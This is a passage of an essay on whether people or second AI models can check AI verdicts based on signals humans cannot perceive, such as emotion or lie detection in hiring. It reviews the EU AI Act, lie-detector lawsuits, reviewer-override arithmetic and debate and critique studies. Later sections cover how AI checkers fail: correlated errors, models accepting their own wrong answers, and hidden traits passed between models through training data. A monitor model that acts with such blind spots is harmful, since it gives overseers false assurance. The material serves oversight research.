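Defenders of photograph scores might reply that employers already reward talent, which is partly inherited, and that interviewers form impressions of candidates' faces without disclosing them. Interviewers do form such impressions, but that is a fault in interviews. Talent is part of doing the job well, while a face would at most be a sign of it. A hard-working candidate whose face scored poorly would be penalized for how other people with similar faces behave. If a candidate had once been careless but had worked to change, the photograph might not show the change, as Guenzel and colleagues point out. School rank is also an imperfect sign, but candidates know it counts,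 and it partly reflects something they did.

An employer who uses such a signal should therefore at least tell candidates about it and accept evidence that it is misleading in their case. A candidate whose photograph gets a low score for conscientiousness could offer references or do a trial task. The employer would learn far more about the candidate's work from these than from the photograph, and would then have little reason to use the photograph.

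### The European ban on inferring emotions

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble cites serious concerns about the science, listing limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. These correspond to three of the four criteria that Barrett and colleagues applied to facial expressions. The preamble also cites the imbalance of power between employers and workers, and between schools and students.

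The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give many examples of what the ban covers:

| Use | Covered by the ban? |
|---|---|
| Counting how often a newsreader smiles | No |
| Concluding from a frown that an employee is unhappy | Yes |
| Inferring a worker's emotions from how they type | Yes |
| Inferring emotions from the content of a text | No |
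| Detecting a driver's tiredness | No, because it is a physical state |
| Tracking the anger of a call centre's staff | Yes |
| Tracking the anger of its customers | No |
| Recognising applicants' emotions during recruitment | Yes |
| Detecting burnout among employees | Yes, despite the medical exception |

The ban thus allows software to report a facial movement, which people can check, but not to infer the unverifiable feeling behind it. It covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, so it would not apply to an interview product that scores only the transcript.

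The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. Medical uses require an approved medical device, and safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer may measure the anxiety of someone who operates dangerous machinery if a lapse would create a specific danger, but may not use the data to assess that person's performance. A call centre may use emotion recognition to train staff if the results do not affect their employment.

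The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes these guidelines as non-binding and leaves the final interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. Under the guidelines, the ban covers inferring intentions as well as emotions, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the article itself mentions only emotions. This leaves an open question for lie detection, because a company might argue that its software detects an intention to deceive without inferring any emotion.

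Personality scores from photographs also seem to fall outside the ban, because personality is a lasting trait, not an emotion. A separate ban prohibits AI from using biometric data to sort individuals by race, sexuality, union membership, or political, religious or philosophical views, but it does not list personality. Software that scored applicants this way would probably count as high-risk, so a company could sell it if it met certain requirements.

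Those requirements do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and education, according to the National Law Review. The same date applies to emotion recognition outside work and education, which the Act also treats as high-risk. For AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, explains that missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A system that meets the official standards is presumed to comply with the law. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management, so developers still lacked most of the official tests a certificate could build on.

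A use that the AI Act does not ban, such as monitoring customers' anger, may still be illegal under other existing laws. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2022 case in which Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken EU data protection law by using AI to analyse emotions in the voices of customers and employees. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions.

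### Lie-detector law and video interviews

In the United States, lawyers have tried to apply old lie-detector laws to new hiring software. A Massachusetts statute forbids employers to give applicants a lie detector test, which it defines as any device or written examination that purports to help detect deception, verify truthfulness or assess a person's honesty. Because of the word "purports", a test can break the law whether or not it works, and a court does not need to know which signal the software uses.

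Brendan Baker, who applied for a job at the pharmacy chain CVS in January 2021, argued that a HireVue video interview met this definition. The *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) quotes HireVue marketing that said video interviews could help employers "scale your lie detection". It also alleges that HireVue used Affectiva software to analyse candidates' facial expressions. HireVue says it dropped facial analysis in March 2020, before Baker applied. Even so, questions about integrity could still have supported the claim.

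CVS asked the court to dismiss the claim that it had failed to print a legally required notice on job applications saying that lie detector tests are illegal. ArentFox Schiff's *Using New Technology to Vet Job Applicants* reports that the judge refused, finding it plausible that Baker took the interview because he had not seen the notice, which would have "primed him to view the interview more critically". The case settled in July 2024, according to Jones Day's *Increase in Class Actions Alleging Violations of Massachusetts Lie Detector Statute* (2024), so the court never decided whether the interview was a lie detector test. Within two months, the law firm that had sued CVS sued two more retailers over the notice requirement, which nobody had tried to enforce for almost 40 years before 2023.

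A newer dispute concerns a hiring test in which people, rather than software, read faces. On 6 October 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring tests. Its Emotify test asks applicants to match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. The ACLU (2026) argues that the test closely resembles clinical tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic people. State and federal law forbid employers to ask about disabilities or require medical examinations before making a conditional job offer. The ACLU also says in the complaint that Criteria's AI video interviews may work less well for disabled applicants and people with accents.

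The Department has not yet decided whether Criteria broke the law. But every picture in Emotify is in plain view, so making a signal visible does not settle whether an employer may use it. The evidence behind the test may also be weak. If its answer key assumes that each emotion has a standard facial expression, an applicant could lose marks for knowing that a scowl often means something other than anger.

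## What a human reviewer can check

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and companies often promise that a person reviews each verdict. This review is meaningful only if the reviewer can detect errors, correct them, and make the verdicts more accurate overall. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding levels of effective oversight: taking over when a system fails, catching its errors, and making better decisions with the system than either the reviewer or the system would make alone.

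A reviewer can appear to have the power to correct an AI's judgments without really having it. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that make no real difference, such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work. A recruiter who may override any score but never sees the rejected candidates is in much the same position.

### Deferring or overriding

Studying the recording more closely does not help a reviewer who cannot perceive the signal behind a verdict. In any single case, the reviewer can either defer to the system, which adds nothing to accuracy, or override it based on other evidence, such as a candidate's references or a patient's history. Overriding can improve accuracy, but it provides a second opinion about the person without checking the signal.

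Suppose a system gives yes-or-no verdicts and is right with probability a. The reviewer overrides a share h of its wrong verdicts and a share f of its right ones. The final accuracy is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h,

which is higher than a only if

h / f > a / (1 − a).

If a system is right 90 percent of the time, a reviewer improves its accuracy only by being more than nine times as likely to override a wrong verdict as a right one. A reviewer who can't tell them apart overrides both at the same rate (h = f) and lowers accuracy. If this reviewer overrides one verdict in ten, out of 1,000 verdicts they will correct 10 wrong ones and reverse 90 right ones, and accuracy will fall to 82 percent.

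The number of errors a reviewer catches can be a misleading measure of skill. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI overseers, borrows a distinction from signal detection theory between sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer distinguishes flawed verdicts from sound ones, and the criterion is how much evidence of a problem they need before rejecting a verdict. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious catches more errors without getting any better at recognising them. Greater suspicion may still be reasonable if one kind of error is much worse than the other, as when a false accusation does more harm than a missed lie.

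Reviewers who have good evidence of their own can still combine it badly with the system's output. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings. If a radiologist and the AI both respond to the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent readings.

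### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation helps a reviewer decide only to the extent that it lets the reviewer verify the answer. In the paper's example, if an AI says that a maze has a route to the exit, a person would have to solve the maze to check. If the AI also highlights the route, the person can trace it with a finger in seconds. This check can confirm that a route exists but cannot rule one out, because the highlighted route may run into a wall while another reaches the exit.

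Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with AI did better than people or AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. The remaining three showed a gain, but people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. This fits the theory closely, though Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known.

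On this account, a faithful explanation can be useless for judging a single case. Suppose an explanation for a low interview score cites the width of the candidate's first formant. A recruiter can't hear that but could measure it with audio software. The measurement would confirm a fact about the recording, but only research on many employees could support the prediction that the candidate would do the job badly. By contrast, a reviewer can settle the question about the maze by checking the highlighted route. A nurse can verify a camera's pulse reading without any explanation by counting the beats at the wrist. An imperceptible signal is therefore a serious obstacle only when the reviewer can't check the answer.

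An explanation can also expose a bad reason for a judgment, such as a mark outside the lung used to diagnose cancer. But the patient may have cancer anyway, so the reviewer still has to make the diagnosis from scratch. Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions like this one and accept that faithful explanations can help developers and auditors find faults in a model.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers of court cases were 5.3 percentage points more accurate with an assistant that supplied citations they could check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

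### What people do with a lie detector's verdict

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, tested how people use verdicts they cannot easily verify. They asked volunteers to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and trained a language model on 1,536 of these. Then 2,040 other people, the judges, each read one statement and decided whether it was a lie. Judges knew that half the statements were lies, earned £0.50 for a correct answer, and knew that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus.

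The researchers randomly divided the judges into four groups of 510. One group had no algorithm, and another always saw the algorithm's verdict. The other two could request the verdict for £0.05, but in one of them the researchers withheld it and refunded the money.

| Group | Correct | Accused the writer of lying |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 46.5% | 19.2% |
| Always saw the verdict | 56.5% | 30.4% |
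| Could buy the verdict | 50.8% | 31.8% |
| Requested verdicts withheld | 48.4% | 23.1% |
| Algorithm alone | 66.9% | 63.9% |

Seeing the algorithm's verdict made judges more accurate, but they would have been more accurate still if they had always followed it. We can calculate from the published percentages that judges who always saw the verdict overrode 83 of the 169 wrong verdicts (49 percent) and 136 of the 341 right ones (40 percent). They were 1.2 times as likely to override a wrong verdict as a right one, but they needed to be about twice as likely for their overrides to correct as many errors as they introduced.

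Even this small advantage came mostly from a general reluctance to accuse. Judges rejected 60 percent of the algorithm's accusations but only 13 percent of its "true" verdicts, and most of its errors were false accusations. Someone who overrode verdicts at those rates without reading the statements would have been right about 54.6 percent of the time, compared with the judges' 56.5 percent.

When judges had to pay to see the lie detector's verdict, about a third did. If the verdict was an accusation, they followed it 85 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for judges who were shown the verdict automatically. A reviewer who chooses to consult a lie detector may therefore be a weak check on it.

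In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) gave 373 people ten statements each, about matters such as surgery or a car accident. Participants saw a fictitious AI's verdict on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true) and gave their own answer on a second slider. The AI was right 89 percent of the time for one group and 54 percent of the time for the other.

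The better model's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.76 after people adjusted its verdicts. The weaker model's rose from 0.54 to 0.57, but the change was not statistically significant. On average, people moved the better model's accusations 17 points towards "true", but its "true" verdicts only 3 points towards "lie". They also moved confident accusations further than hesitant ones. The slider may explain part of that effect, since an accusation near −50 has little room to move except towards "true". The researchers had also assigned the confidence levels at random, so confident verdicts were no more likely to be right and people lost no information by discounting the confidence. The fall in AUC is therefore stronger evidence than the treatment of confident accusations that people's adjustments did harm.

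Both experiments used written statements, so the reviewers could read everything the model used, but they still couldn't tell when the model was wrong. Reviewers who can't perceive the evidence are unlikely to do better, unless they know something else about the case.

### When people improve on the system

People are unusually bad at detecting lies. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments on many tasks. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the ordinary variation between people. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23).

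The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, combining them brought a gain of 0.46 over the better of the two. When the AI was better, it brought a loss of 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

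Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. The inequality above implies that reviewers have to be more discriminating as the system gets better. Both are reasons to doubt that human review will work well for imperceptible signals, since an organisation usually adopts such a system because it does better than people who can't use the signal.

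*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the average loss disappears in the studies from 2022 and 2023, but a successor by the same team, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found it again in almost entirely new studies of generative AI. AI agents carried out the review, which covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Gains over people working alone were larger when explanations were provided, possibly only because the explanations persuaded people to follow a superior AI. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks, so the size of these effects in real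 workplaces is uncertain.

Reviewers may still follow biased advice when they can see what it is based on. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. Some received advice from an AI that favoured men and Germans, and others from one that ignored gender and nationality. The screen showed how much each characteristic counted, and the researchers warned the first group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. Both groups followed the advice equally often, in 55 percent of cases. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

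People sometimes make hiring fairer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters who searched a CV database themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and fairer still when they deliberated more. But these recruiters could judge the candidates without the AI because they could read the CVs.

### Reassurance without substance

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" often makes a system sound safe without specifying what the human does. The phrase suits a remotely operated robot, which sends information to an operator and receives instructions back. In most systems that judge people, the human has no similar way to send instructions back. The paper cites Ben Green's argument that oversight policies can legitimise flawed algorithms and let agencies escape responsibility for the harm. It recommends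 asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it.

Employers have an incentive to advertise human review whether or not it achieves anything. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) describes an experiment in which job seekers chose between profiles that differed in how the employer used AI. They were 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose a profile if a human made the decision after AI suggestions than if AI decided alone. An appeal, an opt-out and a bias audit each had a smaller effect.

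A defender of AI can reply that human experts are opaque too. We rely on doctors and engineers even though people often reach a conclusion quickly and work out the reasons afterwards. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how American courts have overseen expert agencies without acquiring their expertise, by requiring records, published reasons and disclosure. During one technical dispute, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo proposes that courts similarly defer to an agency's use of AI if the agency has audited the system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy.

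Oversight doesn't require an overseer to follow every step. But this supports auditing a system across many decisions, not having one person approve each verdict. Caputo concedes that the courts' methods often check procedure instead of substance. Human expertise deserves trust only where it has been tested. Loconte and colleagues cite research in which police officers were not significantly better than other people at detecting lies.

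### Comparing verdicts with outcomes

The most direct check for a reviewer who cannot perceive the signals is to compare the AI's judgments with later outcomes. A hospital can compare an AI's scan readings with later biopsies, and an employer can compare AI interview scores with later job performance. *Better Together* (2025) reports something close to the employer's check. When recruiters chose finalists using reports from AI interviews, the finalists passed a later interview about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen by CV screening. That later interview was a human judgment, not a measure of job performance, but it was separate from the AI's judgment.

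Such checks need a lot of cases. Suppose a hospital suspects that its scan reader is wrong for 10 percent of men and 15 percent of women. The number of verified cases it needs in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The result is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 men and 680 women. Telling 10 percent from 12.5 percent takes about 2,500 in each group. If the hospital cares about missed tumours and one patient in 50 has a tumour, finding 680 patients with tumours means scanning 34,000 people in each group. A small clinic may never get there, so hospitals would have to pool their results.

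The cases a reviewer checks must also be representative. An employer can't see its mistaken rejections unless it hires a few rejected candidates at random, which is expensive and means acting against its own scores.

#### When the truth never comes out

With emotion or sincerity, the hospital's calculation has nothing to count, because nobody can verify even one case. Using observers' opinions in place of the truth makes the problem harder to see without solving it. Suppose the observers are wrong 20 percent of the time, independently of the system. A system with a true error rate of e will then disagree with them at a rate of

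e + 0.2 − 0.4e.

Suppose human observers are wrong on 20 percent of yes-or-no judgments, and their errors are independent of the system's. Measured against their answers, true error rates of 10 and 15 percent would appear as 26 and 29 percent, and telling them apart would take about 3,500 cases per group. Independence is a generous assumption, because a system trained on such observers' labels may share their mistakes. Without the correct answers, nobody can discover the observers' error rate either, however many cases they collect.

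Some lies are discovered, for example when a document contradicts a statement. But these are probably the clumsier lies, and an honest person who can't prove their honesty never enters the verified data. Laboratory tests avoid this problem, but the comparisons across datasets showed that success there may not carry over outside the laboratory.

### Limiting inputs, measuring twice and abstaining

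A developer can restrict a system to inputs that people can inspect, such as a transcript without the sound. This may reduce accuracy. When Gaudeul and colleagues removed gender and nationality from their lending model, its accuracy fell from 91.7 to 84.5 percent, though they had no separate test set. The restriction gives reviewers a chance to find errors, but the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues shows that people may not take that chance.

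A reviewer can also require a second measurement that works differently, such as an ECG to check a pulse reading taken by camera. If two yes-or-no tests are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they agree in 82 percent of cases, and only about 1.2 percent of the agreed verdicts are wrong. The 18 percent of cases where they disagree need a further test. If both tests make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing, and 10 percent of the agreed verdicts are wrong.

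A system can also abstain when it is unsure. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. If the set contains one answer, the system decides. If it contains several, a person chooses among them, which has improved accuracy on some tasks. The guarantee depends on examples with known answers, so it is unavailable for judgments about emotion, and it can fail when new cases differ from those examples. For instance, a dementia detector that relies on the hum of a fan could be confident but wrong when the room is quiet. Passing hard cases to a person also helps only if that person has other evidence. When the signal is imperceptible, abstaining should usually lead to a different test or to no verdict.

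### Appeal

An appeal lets the person judged add evidence. A diner, for example, might explain that they had forgotten their glasses. To appeal, people first need to know the verdict and its basis. Whoever hears the appeal then needs the power to change the verdict and a way to decide that doesn't depend on the same score, so rerunning the software on the same video would not be enough.

In the hiring experiment, job seekers valued procedural protections such as an appeal about as much when the system made many errors as when it made few. So they may want a chance to be heard for its own sake, as well as to correct mistakes. Appeals can also reveal faults that affect many people, but an employer can't use them to estimate the system's error rate, because many people with a good case never appeal.

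A patient can challenge a diagnosis by asking for a biopsy, and a job candidate rated incompetent can offer to do a trial task. But a candidate whom software rates insincere can offer little beyond their word, which is what the rating calls into doubt. The employer's evidence that the rating is right is no better, so they have good reason to leave it out of the decision.

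## Whether a second AI can do the perceiving

A reviewer who cannot perceive a signal could ask another AI to check the verdict. If that works, it refutes the third premise of the argument against oversight, that nothing else can do the checking. But the reviewer needs a reason to trust the second AI.

Researchers have proposed three arrangements that might provide such a reason. The table shows how each could apply to the invented dementia detector that relies on the hum of a fan.

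| Arrangement | What the AI produces | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | A second model objects that the verdict depends on a hum between the words | Filters out the hum and runs the detector again |
| Debate | One model argues that the speaker's pauses point to dementia, another that the hum explains the verdict | Decides which argument is better |
| Imitative generalisation | Written rules for recognising patients, such as "they pause for longer" | Judges how plausible the rules are and what they imply about each recording |

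### One model criticises another

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critique on programming problems and logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, and the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model, the referee, then decided whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, adding the critic raised the referee's F1 score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the referee accepted fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no clear difference in the other two. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

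The critic helped when it was better than the referee at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the referee checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This rule is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. For imperceptible signals, a critic can easily outdo a person who can't use the signal, but the person may be unable to check its claims. Someone who reads that a voice has a tremor typical of Parkinson's disease can't confirm it by listening, whereas a programmer can run the input that supposedly breaks a program.

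The objection about the hum is more useful because people can test it. If filtering out the hum changes the score, the detector was relying on it, however unreliable the critic is in general. Critics could therefore raise suspicions about cues nobody had thought of, which most explanation tools can't do. A critic's failure to find fault is much weaker evidence, since it may have missed the cue too.

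A critic may also fail to use what it can perceive. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that models comparing two answers about an image tend to favour the one that sounds more informative, even when it doesn't match the image. In one example, a model favoured such an answer when comparing the two, but when asked the question directly, it correctly replied that the image did not show the name in question.

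### Debate before someone who lacks the evidence

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with referees who could not see the evidence. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The referee chose between the answers without reading the story. For comparison, some referees heard instead from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

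| Referee | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The AI referees were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. Their accuracy seems to depend heavily on having an opponent who can expose false claims.

The debaters could also quote the story, and ordinary software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly, so referees didn't have to trust the debaters about what was in the story. For a recording, the equivalent would be a measurement by separate software, such as the loudness of the hum during silences. A reader usually understands how a quotation bears on the question, but learns little from a measured tremor until somebody has studied how often patients and healthy people have one.

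Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, came closer to the problem of imperceptible signals. Two models that could process an image debated a question about it before a referee that could process only text. They debated only when their answers differed. On those questions, the strongest of the four debaters was right 55.0 percent of the time alone. The referee was right 60.5 percent of the time after debates involving that model, and 59.9 percent after hearing only from it. The weakest debater's accuracy rose much more, from 30.7 to 59.3 percent, but much of that gain may have come from its opponents, which were better models.

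The referee was also more than four times the size of the debaters, and many questions required mathematics or college-level knowledge, so it may have corrected their reasoning without being able to tell which of them had read the image correctly. The set-up had no check on what the debaters claimed to see, and Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model could mislead the referee with an invented description.

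People don't always do as well as Khan's referees. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked two-choice questions about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser made no significant difference. This is evidence that debate moves people towards the truth, but one person's verdict was still not much better than chance. A weighted vote among several people reached 65.3 percent. Among AI referees, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

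When nobody knows the correct answer, a debate may show only what the debaters believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions and found that models were more persuasive when they argued for their own prior beliefs. A model that classifies every scowl as anger could persuade a judge that a person who is scowling in concentration is angry.

### Choosing among written hypotheses

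Imitative generalisation tries to put what a model has learned into a form that people can use themselves. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains this idea of Paul Christiano's using photographs of dogs. In the training data, every husky stands on snow. A neural network may learn that white pixels in the bottom half of the image mean "husky", and then fail on a husky standing on grass. Even people who had never heard of the breed would find it more plausible that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

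The method looks for the set of written rules, z, with the highest value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).

P(z) is how plausible people find the rules z before they see the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability people would assign to the correct label y for input x if they accepted the rules. People can't assess thousands of rules against thousands of examples, so models learn to imitate their assessments. People then apply the selected rules to new cases, and a final model learns to imitate those answers.

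Both husky rules fit the training photographs equally well, so the choice between them depends on which one people find more plausible. In the dementia example, the hum fits better than the truth, giving the right answer for 180 of the 200 recordings. Suppose a rule about pauses is right for 160, and people assign probabilities of 0.9 to the hum rule's answers and 0.8 to the pause rule's. The natural logarithms of the probabilities given to the correct answers then sum to about −65 for the hum and −100 for the pauses. The pause rule would be preferred only if people had found it about e³⁵ times as plausible beforehand, which is more than a quadrillion times.

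Even so, anyone who reads a rule that mentions a hum will see what is wrong. A better set of rules could also include a note that the hospital recorded most patients in a noisy room. This would explain the training data, and people would know to ignore the hum elsewhere.

The approach is harder to apply when people can't perceive the cue. Barnes imagines a blind person who has to label the photographs from written instructions. The instructions would have to explain how to calculate edges and shapes from individual pixels. Alternatively, z could be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect, such as ears or fluffy coats, so the person could read the detectors' outputs instead of the pixels. But the notes could be wrong. A snow detector labelled "husky" would fit the training photographs perfectly. Barnes hopes people would notice that ears and tails contribute nothing to it, which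 is much easier with dogs than with features nobody can name.

Barnes calls the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* also says that important details were still missing. The closest practical evidence comes from Glyph, where written descriptions passed a prediction test for only about half of the image concepts.

### When both models make the same mistake

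A second model is of little use as a checker if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Source of the multiple-choice results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if they guessed among the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
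| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33.3% |

The researchers acknowledge that random guessing is a low standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But shared errors are a problem for an overseer whatever their cause. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. A more accurate checker may therefore repeat more of the first model's mistakes than a weaker one would.

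Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent, because models that failed usually chose the same wrong answer.

Models are particularly bad at catching their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) asked six models to check wrong answers to questions about medical images without telling them which model had produced each answer. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models', with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At those ratios, a model that accepts 30 percent of other models' errors would accept about 50 to 79 percent of its own.

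*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) provides a way to calculate what several checks achieve. Let α be the chance that one check passes a particular wrong verdict. If k checks must all approve, and their results are independent for any given verdict, the share of wrong verdicts that get through is

E[αᵏ],

the average over all wrong verdicts. If α is 0.2 for every one of them, three checks let through 0.8 percent. But if the checkers always miss a fifth of the errors and always catch the rest, the average α is still 0.2, and 20 percent get through however many checks there are.

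### Traits that pass through meaningless data

A checker might also pick up faults from the model it is supposed to check, because developers often train one model on another's outputs. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that this can pass on traits that people can't detect in the data, which they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and used them to train a "student" that started as a copy of the same original model. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often.

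The effect can extend to images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained 56 students on numbers alone. In 53 of them, the internal representations of unrelated images moved closer to those of the teacher's topic. For animals and colours, the average shift was only about 5 percent of the distance between images of the topic and images of similar things. It was about the same whether the teacher loved or hated the topic.

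*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains why a shared starting point matters. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal numbers in a particular direction, and a student that starts from the same network can learn the same shift. In a different network, that direction may mean something else.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a shared starting point makes it much easier for a student model to pick up a teacher's preferences, but isn't essential. When teacher and student came from the same small model, 97 percent of students preferred the target animal more strongly than every student in a control group. When the two models differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19 percent did, and the typical effect was far smaller. Preferences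 passed more easily between different models when students learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next word. But that list includes animal names, and removing them sharply reduced the effect.

Subliminal learning through numbers is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they retrained the whole network instead of a small add-on, and that it usually disappeared when they changed the student's instructions. Tang and colleagues produced it with full retraining, but in a much smaller model.

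These studies did not test whether a checker inherits blind spots such as a failure to notice scanner noise, which is very different from a liking for owls. But they show that reading the training data is not enough to rule this out. A developer can avoid the risk by not training the checker on the outputs of the system it will check.

### Choosing a different checker and measuring the overlap

Buying the second model from another company helps only a little. On the Hugging Face questions, coming from the same company raised two models' rate of identical mistakes by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same basic design raised it by 7.6. Models that shared neither still had far more mistakes in common than random guessing would produce.

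Training the second model in a different way may matter more, since adversarial images made for one supervised model seldom fooled models trained without labels. Different training data and labels should also help, since two models trained on the same noisy recordings can both learn to rely on the background hum. The safest option is to give the second model a different kind of evidence, such as an ECG to check a judgment made from camera footage.

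The checker should also form its view without seeing the first model's working. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of independence from the kind that comes from using a different model. Its experiments used only three reviewing models from two developers, so they couldn't separate the benefit of a different model from that of a more capable one.

To measure the overlap, an overseer needs cases with known answers. For yes-or-no verdicts there is only one wrong answer, so the question is how often both models are wrong about the same case:

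R = P(both wrong) / [P(first wrong) × P(second wrong)].

R is 1 if their errors are independent. Suppose each model misreads 100 of 1,000 scans. Independent models would both misread 10 of the same scans, so the checker would catch 90 of the first model's 100 errors. If both misread the same 60 scans, R is 6 and the checker catches only 40. For questions with several possible answers, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes CAPA, a measure that adjusts for accuracy and uses the probabilities models give each answer.

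The test has to use mistakes that the first model actually makes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* warns that a checker can excel at catching random errors but still miss the ones that the model it is paired with tends to make. Planting an artificial cue is therefore a useful first test of a checker, but passing it doesn't show that the checker would detect a natural one.

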